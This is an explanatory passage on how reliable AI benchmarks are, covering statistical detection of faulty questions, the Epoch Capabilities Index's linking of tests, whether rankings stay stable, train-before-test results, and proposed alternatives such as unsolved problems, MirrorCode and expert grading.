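The statistical method found more faults when the team included more models from more organisations, and the team recommends using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. GPQA and HLE were not among the nine tests the team examined, and public data on HLE are still limited. Stanford's AIMS Lab has published question-level HLE results for 19 systems and 1,792 questions, but only 39% of the possible results are available, or about seven per question. Two of the systems scored zero, and another combines the answers of several models,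 so it isn't an independent model.

### When models share mistakes

Correlations can't reveal a wrong answer in the key if the strongest models have memorised that answer. Those models would be marked right and weaker models wrong, so the question would look like an unusually good test of ability. The same can happen if many strong models share a misconception with the question's author.

A sound question will also look faulty if the best models share a misconception that weaker models lack. Deleting that question would raise the best models' scores because the test would no longer measure a real weakness.

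Models from the same developer, or with similar training data, are especially likely to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.1, then 60 models provide about as much information for estimating an average as nine independent models would (60 / (1 + 59 × 0.1) ≈ 8.7).

A question can also look faulty because it tests an unusual skill. About 41% of HLE is mathematics, so a model's total depends heavily on its mathematical ability. If models that are good at mathematics are poor at anatomy, a sound anatomy question could correlate negatively with the total. Truong and colleagues accept that their method depends on a test measuring roughly one ability, and they treat a flag as a reason for expert review, not automatic deletion.

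### Linking different tests

The same mathematics can be used to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose model X scored 90% on an old test and model Y scored 80% on a new one. A third model took both, scoring 95% on the old test and 50% on the new. If both tests have a slope of 1, the new test is harder by 2.94. X's expected score on the new test is then 32%, well below Y's 80%.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used this approach to link 38 tests and 179 models. Their formula treats each whole test as if it were a question:

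score = *σ*(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where *σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−*x*).

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and *α* is the test's slope. The researchers had 1,324 scores, covering about a fifth of the possible combinations of model and test. They excluded models with results on three tests or fewer because such models connect few tests.

Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers about AI, the index includes tests of coding, mathematics, knowledge, writing and work as an agent, and sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model that scores 160 is ahead of GPT-5 by half as much as GPT-5 is ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It isn't 7% more capable than GPT-5, because the index's zero point is arbitrary.

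Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with the length of tasks models can complete, measured by how long those tasks take people. Their estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of task length. GPQA Diamond alone explained 75%, and the median for 18 individual tests with enough data was 62%. This suggests that combining tests captures useful information that most single tests miss.

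A single number can still hide a model's strengths and weaknesses. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images. The basic formula also allows scores from 0% to 100%, although guessing keeps multiple-choice scores above 0% and errors in the answer key keep them below 100%. The difficulty of a very new test is especially uncertain when almost every model fails it.

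If leaked answers raise every model's score on a test equally, the test looks easier and comparisons between models on the index hardly change. But if only newer models have trained on the answers, their higher scores look like progress. Combining dozens of tests in the index dilutes the effect of a leak in one of them, but not the effect of newer models generally having seen more test questions.

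### Can rankings survive bad scores?

In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues that benchmarks can rank models reliably even when the percentages mean little on their own. His evidence comes from earlier AI research on image classification. Models' accuracy changed from one set of images to another, but their ranking stayed much the same. Researchers also built ImageNot, a noisy collection designed to differ from the standard ImageNet test in everything but size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch, the ranking was the same as on ImageNet.

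The evidence doesn't apply directly to language models. The image models in that experiment all learned from the same training set, while language models learn from different and often secret collections of text. Hardt compares this to an exam in which some students have prepared more than others, so a weaker student may get the highest score.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried to even out that preparation. They took 61 models and 24 tests and fine-tuned each model on practice questions for a test before giving it the test. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's *τ*:

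*τ* = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

The average *τ* rose from 0.52 to 0.76. If there are no ties, two tests with the average *τ* would put 76% of model pairs in the same order before the change and 88% after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of tests. For the two mathematics tests, *τ* rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

This is strong evidence that uneven preparation distorts rankings, at least among small models (the largest had 14 billion parameters). The method requires practice questions, which GPQA Diamond is too small to spare, and the freedom to retrain the model, which outsiders don't have for most leading models. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) achieves similar agreement without separate training data, by using reinforcement learning when the model takes the test. Both methods measure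 how well a model could do after preparation, but most customers want to know how it performs as sold.

Rankings of the same models can also change with the choice of questions. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes 100 simulations that drew sets of 1,000 questions in four ways. The broad order of the models stayed the same, but individual models moved up or down and some pairs swapped places. Faulty questions can have a larger effect near saturation. Truong and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last on GSM8K before an earlier team removed the faulty questions, and second from the top afterwards.

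When several rankings are combined, adding new models can also change the order of the existing ones, a problem Hardt relates to the theory of voting. Suppose A ranks first and B second on two tests, and B ranks first and A second on a third. A has the better average rank, 1.33 against 1.67. Now add two models that rank below both on the first two tests but between B and A on the third. A's average becomes 2 while B's stays at 1.67, so B takes the lead although neither model's answers have changed.

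Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Hardt believes AI tests are fundamentally broken but fixable. The train-before-test results support that view when the goal is to choose between models, but they can't show whether the winner is good enough for a particular job. They also don't support claims that a model has beaten human experts, because people can't receive the same fine-tuning before the test.

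### What could replace the exam

Reweighting questions cannot separate models that answer nearly all of them correctly. In its May essay, Epoch AI therefore proposes harder kinds of task, each with its own drawbacks.

Unsolved mathematics problems have no stored answer that could leak or be wrong, although the program that checks a solution could contain a mistake. Epoch AI sells access to the checking programs for its collection of such problems, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, and promises the same terms to all buyers, with no exclusive rights for any company. This avoids the main objection to its arrangement with OpenAI.

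But solving a problem effectively removes it from the set, and replacements are hard to find. Burnham says that suitable problems have to be interesting, unsolved and checkable by a program, and that AI systems aren't very good at finding them. The result is also more a list of the problems a model has solved than a percentage. That list is valuable evidence of ability but hard to use for comparing ordinary models.

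Optimisation tasks give a more gradual measure. AlgoTune, for instance, measures how much a model can speed up numerical programs. Its scores can keep rising after models overtake people, so the test remains useful.

Longer tasks are closer to ordinary work. In MirrorCode, a model must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, using the documentation and a working copy it can run. Adamczewski expected the test to be very hard, but models had mastered many of its early tasks before release. A model rebuilt a program of about 16,000 lines, a task that Adamczewski guesses would take an unaided engineer several weeks.

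Adamczewski had no measurements of how long people take, so that estimate is a weak expert baseline. Runs can use hundreds of millions of tokens or more, which makes repeated testing expensive. If a program's source code is public, a model may have seen it in training. MirrorCode also specifies exactly what the finished program must do, while much professional work begins with an unclear request.

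Human judges can assess work that has no single correct answer. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges graded AI systems' solutions by the same criteria they used for the students. Epoch AI suggests doing the same in other fields where people already judge each other's work, for example by submitting AI-written papers to conferences or law reviews. Judging both by one standard is a fairer way to compare models with people than setting a model's percentage against an old expert baseline.

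However, expert judgement takes time and varies between judges. A journal can't review thousands of papers each time a company releases a model, and a few acceptances could be luck. Judges may also treat a paper differently if they know an AI system wrote it, so they would need to grade it without knowing who or what wrote it.
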